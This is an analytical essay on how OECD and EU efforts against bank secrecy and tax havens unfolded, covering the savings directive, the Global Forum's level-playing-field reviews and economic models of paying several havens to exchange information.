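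The argument has some force if the aim is to collect revenue, but in 1998 withholding tax hardly applied to foreign savers. Switzerland pointed to its own withholding tax, which had the highest rate in the OECD but covered only interest from Swiss sources. If a Zurich bank held German bonds for a French client, it deducted no Swiss tax, and the French tax office received neither money nor information.

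Switzerland also objected that the report treated low tax rates as a sign of harm and so protected high-tax countries. This objection was weaker, because a low rate was a reason to examine a member's regime but not enough by itself to find it harmful.

Each statement also contains an early form of the level-playing-field argument, directed at the islands. Luxembourg wanted countries with dependencies to ensure that these territories did not stay exempt. Switzerland predicted that a "selective and repressive" approach would give tax havens no incentive to join and might make offshore centres more attractive. Two years later the Isle of Man and the Channel Islands complained about Switzerland and Luxembourg in nearly the same terms. Neither statement mentions what Swiss and Luxembourg banks earned from foreign depositors, presumably a further motive.

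### Four abstentions in 2001

When the OECD dropped the substantial-activities test for havens in November 2001, Luxembourg declared that its earlier abstention still applied. According to an OECD footnote, it also regretted that the new report was further from the goal of combating harmful competition over where economic activity takes place. Luxembourg thus thought the OECD was now too lenient with companies that did nothing locally and still too strict about secrecy. Switzerland noted only that its abstention covered all follow-up work.

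Belgium and Portugal complained more narrowly that the OECD had relaxed its demands on havens but still applied the ring-fencing test to members. The June 2000 list included five Belgian and three Portuguese regimes, so both governments had a direct interest.

The abstentions by Belgium and Portugal did not extend to the whole project. In questions and answers reprinted in New Zealand Inland Revenue's *OECD report on tax havens released* (2001), the OECD's secretariat explained that both countries still approved the reports of 1998 and 2000, and that their objection would not change how the OECD judged the havens' commitments. Belgium later abolished or amended all five of its listed regimes, although it was still complaining about the imbalance in 2006.

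Only Switzerland and Luxembourg had rejected the duty to exchange information on the OECD's terms, but because the condition covered every member, two refusals were enough to keep it from being met. The ITIO overstated the resistance when it counted all four countries as refusing to comply, in a statement carried by the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *OECD progress report ITIO still questions level playing field* (2001).

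### What the reviewers found in 2004 and 2006

In 2000 the OECD postponed its judgement on holding companies, which exist mainly to own shares in other companies and collect their dividends. By early 2004 its reviewers had examined the holding regimes of thirteen countries and found that all of them levied little or no tax. They cleared the regimes of eleven countries. They also cleared Luxembourg's participation exemption, but not its other regime, for what it called 1929 holding companies. They treated Switzerland separately.

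The OECD reported that Switzerland, despite its abstention, was ready to agree on effective exchange of information about holding companies in its bilateral tax treaties. Under this concession, a German tax inspector could ask about a Swiss holding company once the two countries had agreed the necessary treaty terms, but not about a dentist's savings account. The OECD accepted the concession despite this limit, and by 2006 it classed the Swiss holding regime as not harmful.

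Luxembourg had submitted amendments to its parliament to bring the 1929 regime into line with the European Union's code of conduct on business taxation. The OECD's tax committee remained concerned that the amendments did not address the lack of effective exchange of information. Luxembourg replied by recalling its 1998 abstention and the reasons for it. Its parliament passed the amendments in June 2005, but in its 2006 update the OECD found that they had not solved the problem and classed the regime as harmful.

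Luxembourg then abstained again. It pointed out that EU finance ministers had accepted the amended regime under the code of conduct, and that it was in a legal dispute with the European Commission over whether the regime was an unlawful subsidy. It was the only country with regimes still labelled "harmful". Switzerland and Belgium had settled the other two cases left open in 2004. Switzerland had withdrawn the circular behind its "50/50 practice", and Belgium had dropped a proposed new regime for co-ordination centres.

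The committee nevertheless declared that its work on members' regimes had "fully achieved its initial aims". The update contains no proposal for defensive measures against Luxembourg. The Bahamas had asked in 2002 for members and non-members to face the same measures if they failed to comply, but Luxembourg, a member, faced none after failing the OECD's own test.

### How the savings directive worked

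The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2003/48/EC of 3 June 2003 on taxation of savings income* (2003) covered interest on ordinary bank deposits, which the OECD's reviews had left aside. The Council, in this case the member governments' finance ministers, must adopt tax laws of this kind unanimously, so any member with strict bank secrecy could have blocked the directive.

The directive introduced automatic exchange of information for most member states. A bank that paid interest to an individual living in another member state had to report her name, address, account number and the amount of interest. The bank's government then passed the data to her home tax authority at least once a year, within six months of the end of the tax year.

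The directive covered only interest paid to individuals. It left out pensions and insurance benefits. If a saver put her account in the name of a company, the bank generally had nothing to report.

Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg received a transitional exception, which the ministers justified by "structural differences". They would send no data but would still receive it from the other countries. Instead, their banks would deduct a withholding tax of 15 per cent in the first three years, 20 per cent in the next three and 35 per cent after that. Each government would keep a quarter of the revenue and send the rest to the saver's home country. Austria and Belgium had both approved the OECD's 1998 report, so support for the OECD project did not imply a willingness to report accounts automatically.

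Suppose Clara Holm, the invented dentist, lives in an EU country with automatic exchange and keeps her million euros in a Luxembourg bank. She earns 40,000 euros a year in interest and owes 16,000 euros in tax on it at home.

| Period | Rate | Tax withheld | Luxembourg keeps | Her home country receives | What she saves by not declaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 15% | €6,000 | €1,500 | €4,500 | €10,000 |
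| Years 4 to 6 | 20% | €8,000 | €2,000 | €6,000 | €8,000 |
| From year 7 | 35% | €14,000 | €3,500 | €10,500 | €2,000 |

If Holm declares the interest in the first year, her home country credits the 6,000 euros against her bill and she pays the remaining 10,000. Of the 16,000 euros she pays in total, Luxembourg keeps 1,500 and her home country receives 14,500. She could instead authorise the bank to report her interest. The bank would then deduct nothing, and her home country would collect the full 16,000 euros.

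The last row partly supports the Swiss and Luxembourg case for withholding, since at 35 per cent Holm has little left to gain from hiding the interest. But her tax office still does not know that she has a million euros in Luxembourg. If she built up the deposit from patients' fees that she never declared, the withholding tax recovers none of the tax she owes on them and gives the office no reason to look for it.

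### A start that depended on other countries

The ministers feared that savers would move their money out of the EU as soon as banks inside it began to report or to deduct tax. In the preamble they listed the places that worried them: the United States, Switzerland, Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco, San Marino and the members' own dependent or associated territories. They then made the start of the directive conditional.

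The directive would apply from 1 January 2005 provided that Switzerland and the four small European states applied equivalent measures from the same date. The Channel Islands, the Isle of Man and the relevant Caribbean territories also had to introduce automatic exchange or, during the transitional period, the withholding tax. The Council would decide unanimously, at least six months before that date, whether these conditions would be met. If they would not, it had to set a new date.

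The United States was on the list in the preamble but not in this condition, so the EU could go ahead without it. Neither the list nor the condition included the Bahamas, Panama, Hong Kong or Singapore, although money could move there as well.

The condition delayed the directive by six months. In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 19 July 2004 on the date of application* (2004), ministers concluded that some of the outside measures would not be in force in time and moved the start to 1 July 2005, when the directive took effect. According to the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *EUSD Developments* (2004), the EU reported that it had already settled all matters of substance with Switzerland, the four small states and the territories.

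### What Switzerland asked for

According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2004), the Swiss government adopted its negotiating position in January 2002 but refused to begin talks on savings until the EU had agreed to negotiate on a series of other subjects. The Council adopted the mandates for those negotiations on 17 June, and the savings talks opened the next day.

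During the talks, Switzerland asked for the tax relief that EU companies enjoyed on dividends, interest and royalties passing between related firms. It got the relief, which the Commission described as recognition of Switzerland's co-operation. Spain, however, would grant it only after reaching an agreement with Switzerland on exchanging information in fraud cases. By contrast, a small centre that signed a tax information exchange agreement (TIEA) with a large country normally got no tax relief in return.

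The resulting *Agreement between the European Community and the Swiss Confederation* (Official Journal, 2004) required Swiss banks to deduct tax at the same three rates as Luxembourg's. It also required Switzerland to hand over three quarters of the revenue. Switzerland would answer requests for information only in cases of tax fraud "or the like", meaning offences as serious as fraud under the law of the country that received the request. Swiss law did not treat merely leaving income off a tax return as fraud, so Holm's tax office would normally have got no information.

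Switzerland also made its application of the agreement conditional on the EU's dependent territories, the four small European states and the United States introducing equivalent measures on the same date. If one of them later stopped, Switzerland could too. For example, if Monaco had abandoned its withholding tax in 2007, Switzerland could have suspended the agreement after two months' notice, but would have had to resume it once Monaco restored the tax. In an attached memorandum, the EU promised to seek similar measures from "other important financial centres", but this required it only to hold discussions.

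The agreement between Switzerland and the EU took effect on 1 July 2005, although the Council had not yet found that the United States was committed even to exchanging information on request. The two sides could jointly decide whether the condition on the United States was met, and they evidently preferred to let the agreement start rather than read the condition strictly.

### When Luxembourg's exception would end

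The directive also tied the end of the exception to other countries' conduct. Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg would have to switch to automatic exchange at the end of the first full fiscal year after both of two conditions had been met. First, Switzerland and the four small European states had to have agreements in force to exchange information on request about interest payments, while continuing to levy the withholding tax. Second, the Council had to agree unanimously that the United States was committed to exchanging information on request.

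The European condition did not require full parity, since Luxembourg would have had to report every account automatically while its Swiss rival only answered individual requests and collected a tax. The Bahamas wanted its competitors to assume equivalent obligations, so in that respect its condition was harder to meet.

The condition was harder to meet in another respect, because Luxembourg had a vote on whether it was met. The Council had to approve the agreements with the five countries unanimously, and also had to agree unanimously that the United States was committed to exchanging information on request. Even if American officials had promised this in 2006, Luxembourg could have rejected the promise as inadequate and kept its own exception.

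The ministers took their definition of exchange on request from the OECD's 2002 model agreement, which committed jurisdictions had helped to write. EU law made that definition the test for Switzerland, which had abstained from the project that produced it.

| Who could wait | For whom | What the others had to do | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Bahamas, in its 2002 commitment | All OECD members and competing non-members | Assume equivalent obligations | No agreed arbiter |
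| EU members, before starting the directive | Switzerland, four small European states and the territories | Apply equivalent measures from the same date | The Council, unanimously |
| Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg, before automatic exchange | Switzerland, the four small states and the United States | Exchange on request, or for the United States commit to it | The Council, unanimously |
| Switzerland, before applying its agreement | The United States, the four small states and the territories | Apply equivalent measures from the same date | Switzerland and the EU together |

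### Whether this excused the small centres

The small centres could fairly argue that Europe had adopted their reasoning. EU ministers had written into law that money would flee to any competitor left outside, and they refused to move first even though they had far more influence over Switzerland than any island had. If that risk justified caution in France and Britain, it also did in the Bahamas, where finance made up a larger share of the economy.

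In October 2003 the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, an American lobby group that opposed the OECD project, argued in a study that the directive might have satisfied the havens' condition but had "collapsed" when the United States, Britain, Switzerland and Luxembourg refused to share information on foreign investors. The Bahamas Financial Services Board summarised the study in *Level Playing Field*. The group was right about Switzerland and Luxembourg but wrong about Britain, which had to report automatically under the directive, and the directive did not collapse.

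Europe's example seems to have excused the small centres less than they claimed, for two reasons. EU members attached their condition to automatic exchange, a new and heavier duty, while the Bahamas and others attached theirs to the lighter duty of answering individual requests. EU members also already had a 1977 directive as a basis for exchanging tax information, and it stayed in force while they waited. The European precedent therefore supports a centre that refuses to start automatic exchange until its rivals do, but gives less support to one that refuses to answer requests about named taxpayers. Switzerland and Luxembourg were resisting even the lighter duty, so the small centres' complaint was strong against those two and much weaker against most other OECD members.

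From July 2005, while they held out, Luxembourg and Switzerland had to collect tax from foreign savers and give up three quarters of it. The Channel Islands and the Isle of Man had to accept similar terms under the directive. An independent centre such as the Bahamas had no comparable duty while it waited, although it had signed its agreement with the United States.

Each condition was reasonable on its own, but together they let almost everyone wait for someone else. The Bahamas, which had made exchange of information on savings income depend on a standard that the EU was still negotiating, could wait for Luxembourg. Luxembourg could wait for Switzerland and the United States. Switzerland had promised information only in cases of fraud or the like and had set no date for going further. None of them broke a promise by not acting. Switzerland and Luxembourg changed their policies in March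 2009, although neither of the events that would have ended Luxembourg's exception had occurred.

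## How the Global Forum tested whether the rules were equal

Under the commitment letters, nobody was responsible for deciding when a centre's competitors had done enough. The governments in the Global Forum began to examine that question together in October 2003. They later compared the laws of 82 countries but never ruled on whether any particular centre's condition was met.

### The admission at Ottawa

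Representatives of 40 governments met in Ottawa on 14 and 15 October 2003. Each side supplied a chair: Gabriel Makhlouf of the OECD's tax committee, and Terepai Maoate, the deputy prime minister and finance minister of the Cook Islands. Rowena Bethel, a legal adviser to the finance ministry, represented the Bahamas, according to the Bahamas Financial Services Board (BFSB).

BFSB's *OECD's Global Forum on Taxation* reproduces the chairs' closing statement, which records the participants' view that a global level playing field "does not yet exist". They wanted to review the standards that financial centres applied and to involve significant centres then outside the Forum, including Singapore and Hong Kong. "Virtually all" participants reaffirmed their commitments and accepted that they had to keep working on bilateral arrangements for exchanging information.

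The OECD repeated the admission in its progress report of early 2004. Until then, a centre that invoked its condition had to rely on its own view of what Switzerland or Singapore had done, but now it could quote the OECD. However, the participants had not agreed that an uneven playing field suspended anyone's duties.

The Center for Freedom and Prosperity, the American lobby group that opposed the project, did draw that conclusion. Before the meeting, it argued that low-tax jurisdictions had no obligation to give in to the OECD because the condition was unmet, according to BFSB's *No Level Playing Field* (2003). On 13 October it held a roundtable in Ottawa with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, for more than 40 representatives of over 15 jurisdictions. After the Forum it announced that the OECD had "suffered a major defeat". BFSB's *Absence of Level Playing Field?* quotes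 the Center's president, Andrew Quinlan, as saying that the "tax harmonization effort has hit a brick wall".

The Center's argument held for the Bahamas but not for the Cayman Islands, whose commitment had apparently not included a level-playing-field condition. "Harmonization" was also the wrong word for the project, which since 2001 had left havens free to keep a zero tax rate. The Center's aims also differed from those of the havens it was defending. The roundtable's organisers held that a level playing field built on taxing residents' capital abroad would be bad policy anyway. The Center would presumably have opposed the standards even if every OECD member had accepted them, whereas the Bahamas had promised to negotiate on that condition.

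### The Berlin plan and the Melbourne review

A sub-group of the Forum started work in February 2004, and the full Forum approved the sub-group's plan at a meeting in Berlin on 3 and 4 June. According to Mondaq's *Global Forum on Taxation*, Quinlan's group had predicted that the OECD would use the meeting to "convince" the small centres that the playing field was already level. The participants instead agreed on an objective and a way to measure progress towards it.

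BFSB's *Global Level Playing Field* describes the objective as reaching high standards in a way that "permits fair competition between all countries, large and small". Countries would improve their own laws and negotiate agreements with each other. Together they would review financial centres' practices, evaluate whether the playing field had become level, and bring in significant centres that were still outside. The sub-group added that no country should profit from staying out. In November the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed the idea that centres which rejected the standards should not benefit from doing so.

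Under the Berlin plan, governments would negotiate treaties while they were still levelling the playing field. The Bahamian finance minister had wanted competitors to take on their obligations first. The Bahamas joined the Berlin process, but as far as the record shows, it did not give up this condition.

The sub-group eventually had eighteen members, ten from outside the OECD and eight from inside. The United States had a seat, unlike in the 2001 working group. Switzerland, Luxembourg, Singapore and Hong Kong did not, so the small centres again worked out a procedure without several of the competitors they worried about most.

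The Forum met in Melbourne on 15 and 16 November 2005 and reviewed a draft report on 81 countries. More than 130 representatives of 55 governments attended, some from economies outside the Forum. According to a footnote, these guests did not share all the views in the paper. BFSB's *Global Forum Reports on Progress and Next Steps* describes a concession to the centres, in which participants agreed that the OECD's June 2000 list was a historical judgement and that any country using a blacklist derived from it should take account of current facts. Spain, for example, had a list of more than 45 jurisdictions and withheld several tax exemptions from dealings with them.

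The OECD planned to release the final report on 29 May 2006, according to BFSB's *OECD To Publish Global Forum Report* (2006). By then the report covered 82 countries.

### What the questionnaire measured

The governments answered a standard questionnaire about their legal and administrative rules as they stood on 31 December 2005, which was also the committed jurisdictions' deadline for reform. The drafters took the questions from the requirements of the 2002 model agreement. Each government could comment on its entries before publication.

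OECD's *Tax Co-operation 2006* (2006) presents the answers country by country. They cover the agreements under which a country could exchange tax information, its authorities' access to bank records, and the information available on the owners and accounts of companies, trusts, partnerships and foundations. The main results appear in the evidence that the OECD's tax director gave to the US Senate Finance Committee a year later. Owens (2007), in *Written Testimony of Jeffrey Owens*, reported the following:

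| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Bank records | Guatemala, Nauru and Panama could not obtain them for any exchange of tax information |
| Bank records, serious fraud only | A small minority, such as Andorra, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg and Switzerland |
| Domestic tax interest required | Cyprus, Hong Kong, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore |
| Company ownership | Information available in 74 countries, usually on the legal owner |
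| Partnership ownership | Information available in 45 countries |
| Bearer shares | Still allowed in a large number of countries |

Under a domestic tax interest requirement, a tax authority may collect information for a foreign partner only if it also needs the information for its own taxes. If the Australian tax office asked Singapore about an Australian's deposit, Singapore could refuse because no Singapore tax depended on the answer.

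Seventy-four countries had company ownership records, but these do not always identify the person who benefits from the shares. The legal owner named in the register may be a lawyer holding them for someone else. Owens said that information on beneficial owners was available in far fewer countries. Bearer shares make the problem worse because they need no named owner.

The survey found shortcomings among both OECD members and the havens that had made commitments. Luxembourg and Switzerland, both OECD members, still protected bank records in most tax cases. The OECD's *Improving Access to Bank Information for Tax Purposes* (2007) records that Austria and Belgium also had strict limits, and that all four countries refused to accept the new clause on bank information in the OECD's model tax treaty. Cyprus, Nauru and Panama had promised the OECD that they would have effective exchange of information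 in place by the date of the survey, but their laws did not yet allow it.

The questionnaire covered what a country's law permitted but not how its officials used those powers. A centre whose tax authority had the power to obtain bank statements would have received the same entry whether it had answered fifty foreign requests that year or ignored them all. The tables therefore could not show how many requests governments had received, how long they took to reply or whether the replies were useful.

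*Assessing the Playing Field*, a study for the Commonwealth Secretariat, points out that the Global Forum's assessment did not add up the shortcomings it listed or rank countries by them. Readers could learn that Panama lacked access to bank records and that Germany allowed bearer shares, but had to decide for themselves which mattered more. The Berlin plan had called for an evaluation of whether the playing field was level, and the country tables left most of that evaluation undone.

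### The Commonwealth's second look

Camille Stoll-Davey (2007), in *Assessing the Playing Field*, tried to make the missing comparison. She examined the entries for 25 of the 82 countries. Ten were OECD members, eight belonged to the ITIO (the small centres' own organisation), and seven belonged to neither. She chose the 25 to vary in geography, population and income, and also drew on interviews with officials from small states.

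The Commonwealth Secretariat was not a neutral sponsor. In its foreword to the study, it accused the OECD project of having "threatened to destroy" a new source of growth for small states, and said it had been helping them seek redress. Stoll-Davey first presented the study at an ITIO meeting in the Cayman Islands in September 2006. But anyone could check her main evidence, because it came from the OECD's own published assessment.

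She found that almost every country had some means of exchanging tax information and some limits on what it could provide. Nothing in the assessment indicated that the OECD members had better frameworks overall. She listed no defects for five of the 25 countries: Japan, the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands, Mauritius and Bahrain. She counted bearer shares as a weakness in all but one of the ten OECD members, Japan, but in only two of the eight ITIO countries, Samoa and Vanuatu. The United States lost marks because states such as Delaware and Nevada did not reliably record who really owned the companies registered there.

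These comparisons undermine the assumption that the small centres lagged behind, but they do not establish that the two groups were equal. Stoll-Davey's ten OECD members include Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland, three of the four OECD countries that restricted bank information most. Such countries make up 30 per cent of her OECD group but were only about 13 per cent of the OECD's membership, so the sample makes the organisation look more secretive than it was. She also did not weigh how serious each defect was. Samoa and Vanuatu could exchange information only in criminal tax cases, which is a much more serious defect than Germany's tolerance of bearer shares.

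Stoll-Davey also cites an International Monetary Fund finding that offshore centres complied better, on average, than the other jurisdictions the Fund had assessed. That finding came from the Fund's work on the financial sector, and a well-supervised bank can still withhold its customers' names from a foreign tax office.

The most serious problem is that good domestic law is useless to a foreign tax office that has no information exchange agreement with the jurisdiction. The Cayman Islands had a sound framework in 2006 but only one such agreement, with the United States. A Canadian inspector who wanted the records of an account in Grand Cayman would have had no agreement under which to request them.

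### Equal duties or equal treaties

Stoll-Davey used the shortage of treaties to criticise the large countries. The commitment letters had dealt with equal duties, and she also demanded access to the same kinds of agreement. Influential states normally exchanged information under double tax treaties, which also provided tax relief, while the OECD usually offered small centres only a tax information exchange agreement (TIEA), without that relief.

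The treaty counts in *Assessing the Playing Field* support her description. The ten OECD members in the sample had 739 double tax treaties between them, an average of 74 each. The eight ITIO countries had 45, an average of fewer than six, and 30 of those came from a single Caribbean treaty to which Barbados, St Kitts and Nevis, and St Lucia all belonged. The contrast is sharper when the counts stand beside the limits that each country placed on information:

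| Country | Double tax treaties | TIEAs | Main limit on information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 68 | 0 | Only in cases of tax fraud or the like |
| Singapore | 49 | 0 | Only if needed for Singapore's own taxes |
| Luxembourg | 46 | 0 | Restricted bank records in civil cases |
| United Arab Emirates | 25 | 0 | Gaps in ownership and trust records |
| Cayman Islands | 0 | 1 | None listed |
| British Virgin Islands | 0 | 1 | None listed |
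| Samoa | 0 | 0 | Criminal cases only |

Switzerland and Singapore had dozens of full treaties despite their secrecy, while the Cayman Islands had a clean entry but no full treaties. Willingness to exchange information evidently did not determine which jurisdictions got full treaties. Trade and political influence probably explain most of the difference, since large economies have more cross-border business for a treaty to cover.

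To show how exclusion from tax treaties can lose a country investment, Stoll-Davey imagines an investor whose home country taxes his income at 25 per cent and gives no relief for foreign taxes. He can invest in either of two countries that normally withhold 25 per cent from payments abroad, but one has a treaty with his home country that cuts the rate to 5 per cent. On a return of 100 dollars, he keeps 70 dollars in the treaty country and 50 in the other, so he invests in the treaty country.

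The arithmetic is right, but the example does not fit the typical haven. The country that receives the investment sets the withholding tax and could cut it to 5 per cent without a treaty. A haven with no income tax usually has no withholding tax to cut. A treaty would instead help it by lowering the tax that large countries withhold on payments to companies registered there.

Large countries had reasons to avoid giving that benefit. Several Caribbean territories had once belonged to the treaty network through extensions of a 1945 agreement between Britain and the United States. The United States cancelled many of these arrangements around 1983 because residents of third countries were using them to reduce American withholding tax. Stoll-Davey argues that the United States could have rewritten the treaties to prevent abuse. She adds that the cancelled arrangements had provided for exchange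 of information, so cancelling them helped create the gap that the OECD later complained about.

The United States originally rewarded countries for signing tax information exchange agreements (TIEAs), offering them trade benefits in the 1980s under its Caribbean Basin Initiative. It was a party to almost two-thirds of the 46 TIEAs in the 2006 assessment, and most of the others existed alongside a double tax treaty. In Stoll-Davey's view, the OECD kept the American threat but dropped the trade benefits. She quotes the tax lawyer Marshall Langer on a Caribbean signatory: "It must give information, but it gets nothing in return." A former attorney general of Samoa, whom she names as Ms Latu, saw a "vicious circle" in which small countries lack the economic influence to obtain treaties and then stay weak because they have no treaties.

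### The OECD's answer

The OECD accepted part of this complaint. The outcome document from Melbourne encouraged countries to make sure both parties benefited from an exchange agreement. But Owens told the senators that OECD countries were "generally unwilling" to sign comprehensive treaties with tax havens. He said some jurisdictions were prolonging negotiations in the hope of a full treaty even though they had no income tax.

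He offered smaller benefits instead. A centre that signed would improve its reputation. Australia and New Zealand had added rules on which country could tax pensions and certain other personal income, and other governments might offer access to their universities. Canada proposed to exempt the active business profits that Canadian companies earned in any country with a TIEA. If a country did not conclude one within five years of being asked, Canada would tax those profits as the companies earned them. In October 2005 the Netherlands had signed a TIEA with the Isle of Man as part of a package with other economic measures, and both governments apparently meant to negotiate a fuller treaty.

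The example of the United Arab Emirates weakens the OECD's case. Its effective income tax rate was zero outside the oil industry, yet eleven OECD countries had double tax treaties with it. Some of those treaties predated Dubai's new financial centre, but Spain signed one in March 2006 and the Netherlands another in May 2007, as the OECD noted in its report on bank information. Both contained the new language on bank records, so a full treaty with a country that hardly taxed income could also secure exchange of information. OECD members were evidently willing to make an exception when the other country was important enough to them.

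The complaint about second-class treaties was therefore largely justified on grounds of fairness, but it was weaker as a reason for a committed jurisdiction to refuse a TIEA. The Bahamian condition, as ministers described it, concerned competitors' obligations, not tax relief. Committed jurisdictions had also helped write the 2002 model TIEA. Some centres that committed later did not accept it as an international standard, because they had not helped draft it.

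### Reform at home, delay abroad

Governments changed their laws while the Forum was at work. By early 2004 the OECD reported that the vast majority of the 33 committed jurisdictions had immobilised or abolished bearer shares. Three years later Owens praised Jersey and Guernsey for high standards of transparency. Among OECD members, Belgium agreed in November 2006 to give the United States bank information on request, and Switzerland signed several treaty amendments that allowed information exchange in fraud cases. Not all of these changes can be attributed to the Forum, because the OECD had been reviewing its members' access to bank records in a separate programme since 2000.

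Treaties came much more slowly. Owens counted 12 TIEAs between OECD countries and offshore jurisdictions since 2000, although his breakdown by country adds up to 14. Eight of the 14, all with the United States, existed before the Ottawa meeting, and only six followed in the next three and a half years. His list shows that 19 of the 33 committed jurisdictions still had no TIEA with any OECD country in May 2007, though a few, such as Mauritius, had double tax treaties. Only four had signed a TIEA with an OECD country other than the United States.

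Some of the delay arose because more than 40 negotiations were under way and small governments had few officials to conduct them. But Owens also said that a small number of jurisdictions had "systematically refused" to negotiate despite promising to. The OECD did not return any of them to its list of uncooperative havens, which had the same five names in 2007 as at the end of 2003. It also did not relist Panama or Nauru, whose laws had failed the survey on the day their promises fell due. The Ottawa admission probably made relisting harder, because the OECD would have had to penalise Panama for restricting bank information while Luxembourg kept its seat.

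The promise that nobody would profit from staying outside was not kept either. Owens complained that Singapore was using its absence from the OECD's list to market itself as "the ultimate secrecy jurisdiction". He warned that OECD countries would have to consider "alternative strategies" if centres did not implement the standards, but announced no measures or dates.

The process seems to have encouraged centres to improve their domestic laws while giving them a respectable reason to postpone information-exchange treaties. Immobilising bearer shares did a centre relatively little harm and improved its entry in the tables. Signing an exchange treaty exposed its customers to foreign tax offices, and the tables showed each year that some rival had not signed one.

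The second annual survey, OECD's *Tax Co-operation 2007* (2007), did not change this. Countries had added nearly 100 exchange arrangements in a year, according to BFSB's *Global Forum on Taxation* (2007). Most were probably ordinary double tax treaties, since Owens's list has only three TIEAs signed between January 2006 and his testimony. The OECD still held that there could be no level playing field while "significant jurisdictions" were unwilling to apply the standards. The Bahamas, a member of the sub-group, had signed no TIEA since its agreement with the United States in 2002, and most of the missing agreements were not signed until the rush of 2009.

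## Why one centre's choice depends on what the others do

Some of the small centres that put off signing treaties were probably stalling, but their complaint about rivals also had an economic basis. When one centre gives up secrecy, hiding money becomes more profitable for the centres that keep it. Economists have modelled this effect in several ways, and a study of bank deposits tests part of it.

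### Buying out two tax havens

*Fighting Multiple Tax Havens* (Elsayyad and Konrad, working paper 2010, journal version 2012) models a high-tax country that pays two tax havens to stop hiding its residents' savings. The country can also represent the OECD as a whole. A haven "closes" when it exchanges information so fully that it is no longer useful to tax evaders. The model uses payments instead of penalties mainly because they are simpler to analyse.

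The country makes its offers first. It then sets its tax rate, any haven still open sets a fee, and residents put their savings where they pay least. Some savings always stay in the country. Some would go only to one particular haven, perhaps because of its language or location, and the rest go to whichever haven is cheaper.

In an invented example, a country's residents own 10 billion euros, and the government can tax that capital at no more than 1 per cent a year. 7 billion stays at home, 1 billion will go only to haven A, 0.5 billion only to haven B, and 1.5 billion to whichever haven charges less. The havens set their fees after the country has set its tax, so they can always match or undercut it, and the whole 3 billion leaves.

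| Havens open | A earns per year | B earns per year |
|---|---|---|
| Both | €10 million | €8 million |
| Only A | €25 million | Nothing |
| Only B | Nothing | €20 million |

When both havens are open, A can always earn 10 million by charging its loyal customers the full 1 per cent. It can also cut its fee to attract the other 1.5 billion, but B does the same, so A still earns 10 million on average. B has fewer loyal customers, so it competes harder for the rest and earns 8 million on average. Once either haven closes, the other can charge everyone the full 1 per cent.

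Closing both havens would bring the government 30 million in extra tax. If it pays only if both accept, 18 million is enough. Haven A knows that if it refuses, B will stay open too, and A will earn no more than its present 10 million. If the government deals with one haven at a time, it can close A for 10 million, but B then has the market to itself and wants 20 million to close. The total of 30 million uses up all the extra tax. Starting with B would cost 33 million.

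Residents lose 12 million either way, because they were paying 18 million in fees and now pay 30 million in tax. Under the joint offer, the government keeps the same amount. Elsayyad and Konrad assume that a euro of revenue is worth more to the country than a euro in private hands, because raising it through other taxes does economic damage. On that assumption, the joint offer is worth making. Under separate offers, the government keeps nothing, so the country would do better to leave both havens open. The result holds for other figures as long as some savings go to the cheaper haven and the government needs revenue badly enough to prefer the highest tax rate. Closing only one haven also leaves the country worse off than closing neither.

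Even a joint offer can fail, because haven A gains nothing by accepting if it expects haven B to refuse. Both may then turn down terms that would suit them. The havens could also use the threat of refusal to get higher payments. The country can counter this threat by promising a small sum to any haven that accepts alone.

Elsayyad and Konrad regard the OECD's campaign as the expensive kind because governments made separate, unlinked agreements. That describes the treaties fairly, but the commitment letters of the Bahamas and others did contain a link. It differed from the one in the model, where the large country sets the condition and makes every haven an offer at once. In 2002 the small centres set the condition, and nobody made a joint offer that included Switzerland and Singapore.

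### Whom to approach first

In the model, if a joint deal is impossible, it is better to start with the strongest haven. In the example, starting with A costs 3 million less. Elsayyad and Konrad note, however, that most of the treaties signed were with smaller havens.

Konrad and Thum (2018), in *The Better Route to Global Tax Coordination*, are less pessimistic about separate deals. They study three countries negotiating about tax coordination in general, with one making the offers. If that country knows exactly what the others will accept, it reaches a complete agreement whether it negotiates with them together or separately. Separate deals cost it more, though, because the last country benefits from the partial deal between the other two and wants compensation for giving that up. The two papers differ because in Konrad and Thum's main case a partial deal benefits the countries that sign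 it, while in the haven model closing one haven harms the country that pays.

The order of negotiations matters more when one country is unpredictable. Konrad and Thum find that complete agreement is then most likely if the leading country negotiates with both others at once, and least likely if it leaves the unpredictable one until last. By that stage, the leading country has gained from its deal with the other country, so it has less to lose from a refusal and offers less.

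The OECD obtained its commitments from small centres while Switzerland was still refusing. Elsayyad and Konrad's argument is a reason against that order, since Switzerland was the leading centre for foreign private wealth. Konrad and Thum's argument applies less clearly, because the Swiss refusal was predictable by then.

### An illustration with four centres

A simpler example, not taken from these papers, shows how the cost grows with the number of havens. Four identical centres sell secrecy and have no costs. Each decides how much business to take on, and the fee, p = 1 − Q, falls as their total business, Q, rises. With n centres open, each takes on 1/(n+1) units of business at a fee of 1/(n+1), so it earns 1/(n+1)².

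| Centres open | Fee | Total business | Each centre earns | Running total if the country pays each leaver its current profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

If a deal takes effect only when all four centres accept, each compares the offer with the 0.04 it earns now, and the total compensation is 0.16. If the centres leave one after another and each receives what it is earning at that moment, the total is about 0.46, almost three times as much. More than half of that goes to the last centre, because once it is the only one left it earns more than all four did together.

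The figure of 0.46 may even be too low, because it assumes that the first centre to leave accepts 0.04 without looking ahead. A centre that expects the others to leave anyway would rather leave last and collect 0.25, so all four have a reason to wait. But the figure of 0.16 depends on the country making a final offer. If the centres can bargain, each has a veto and can demand a share of what the country gains.

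Suppose no government can pay or pressure one of the four centres into joining. If the other three insist that all four must join, no amount of money would produce an agreement, and the three go on earning 0.04 each. If they drop the fourth centre from their condition but still insist on leaving together, the country can close all three for 0.12. If they leave one after another, it pays about 0.21.

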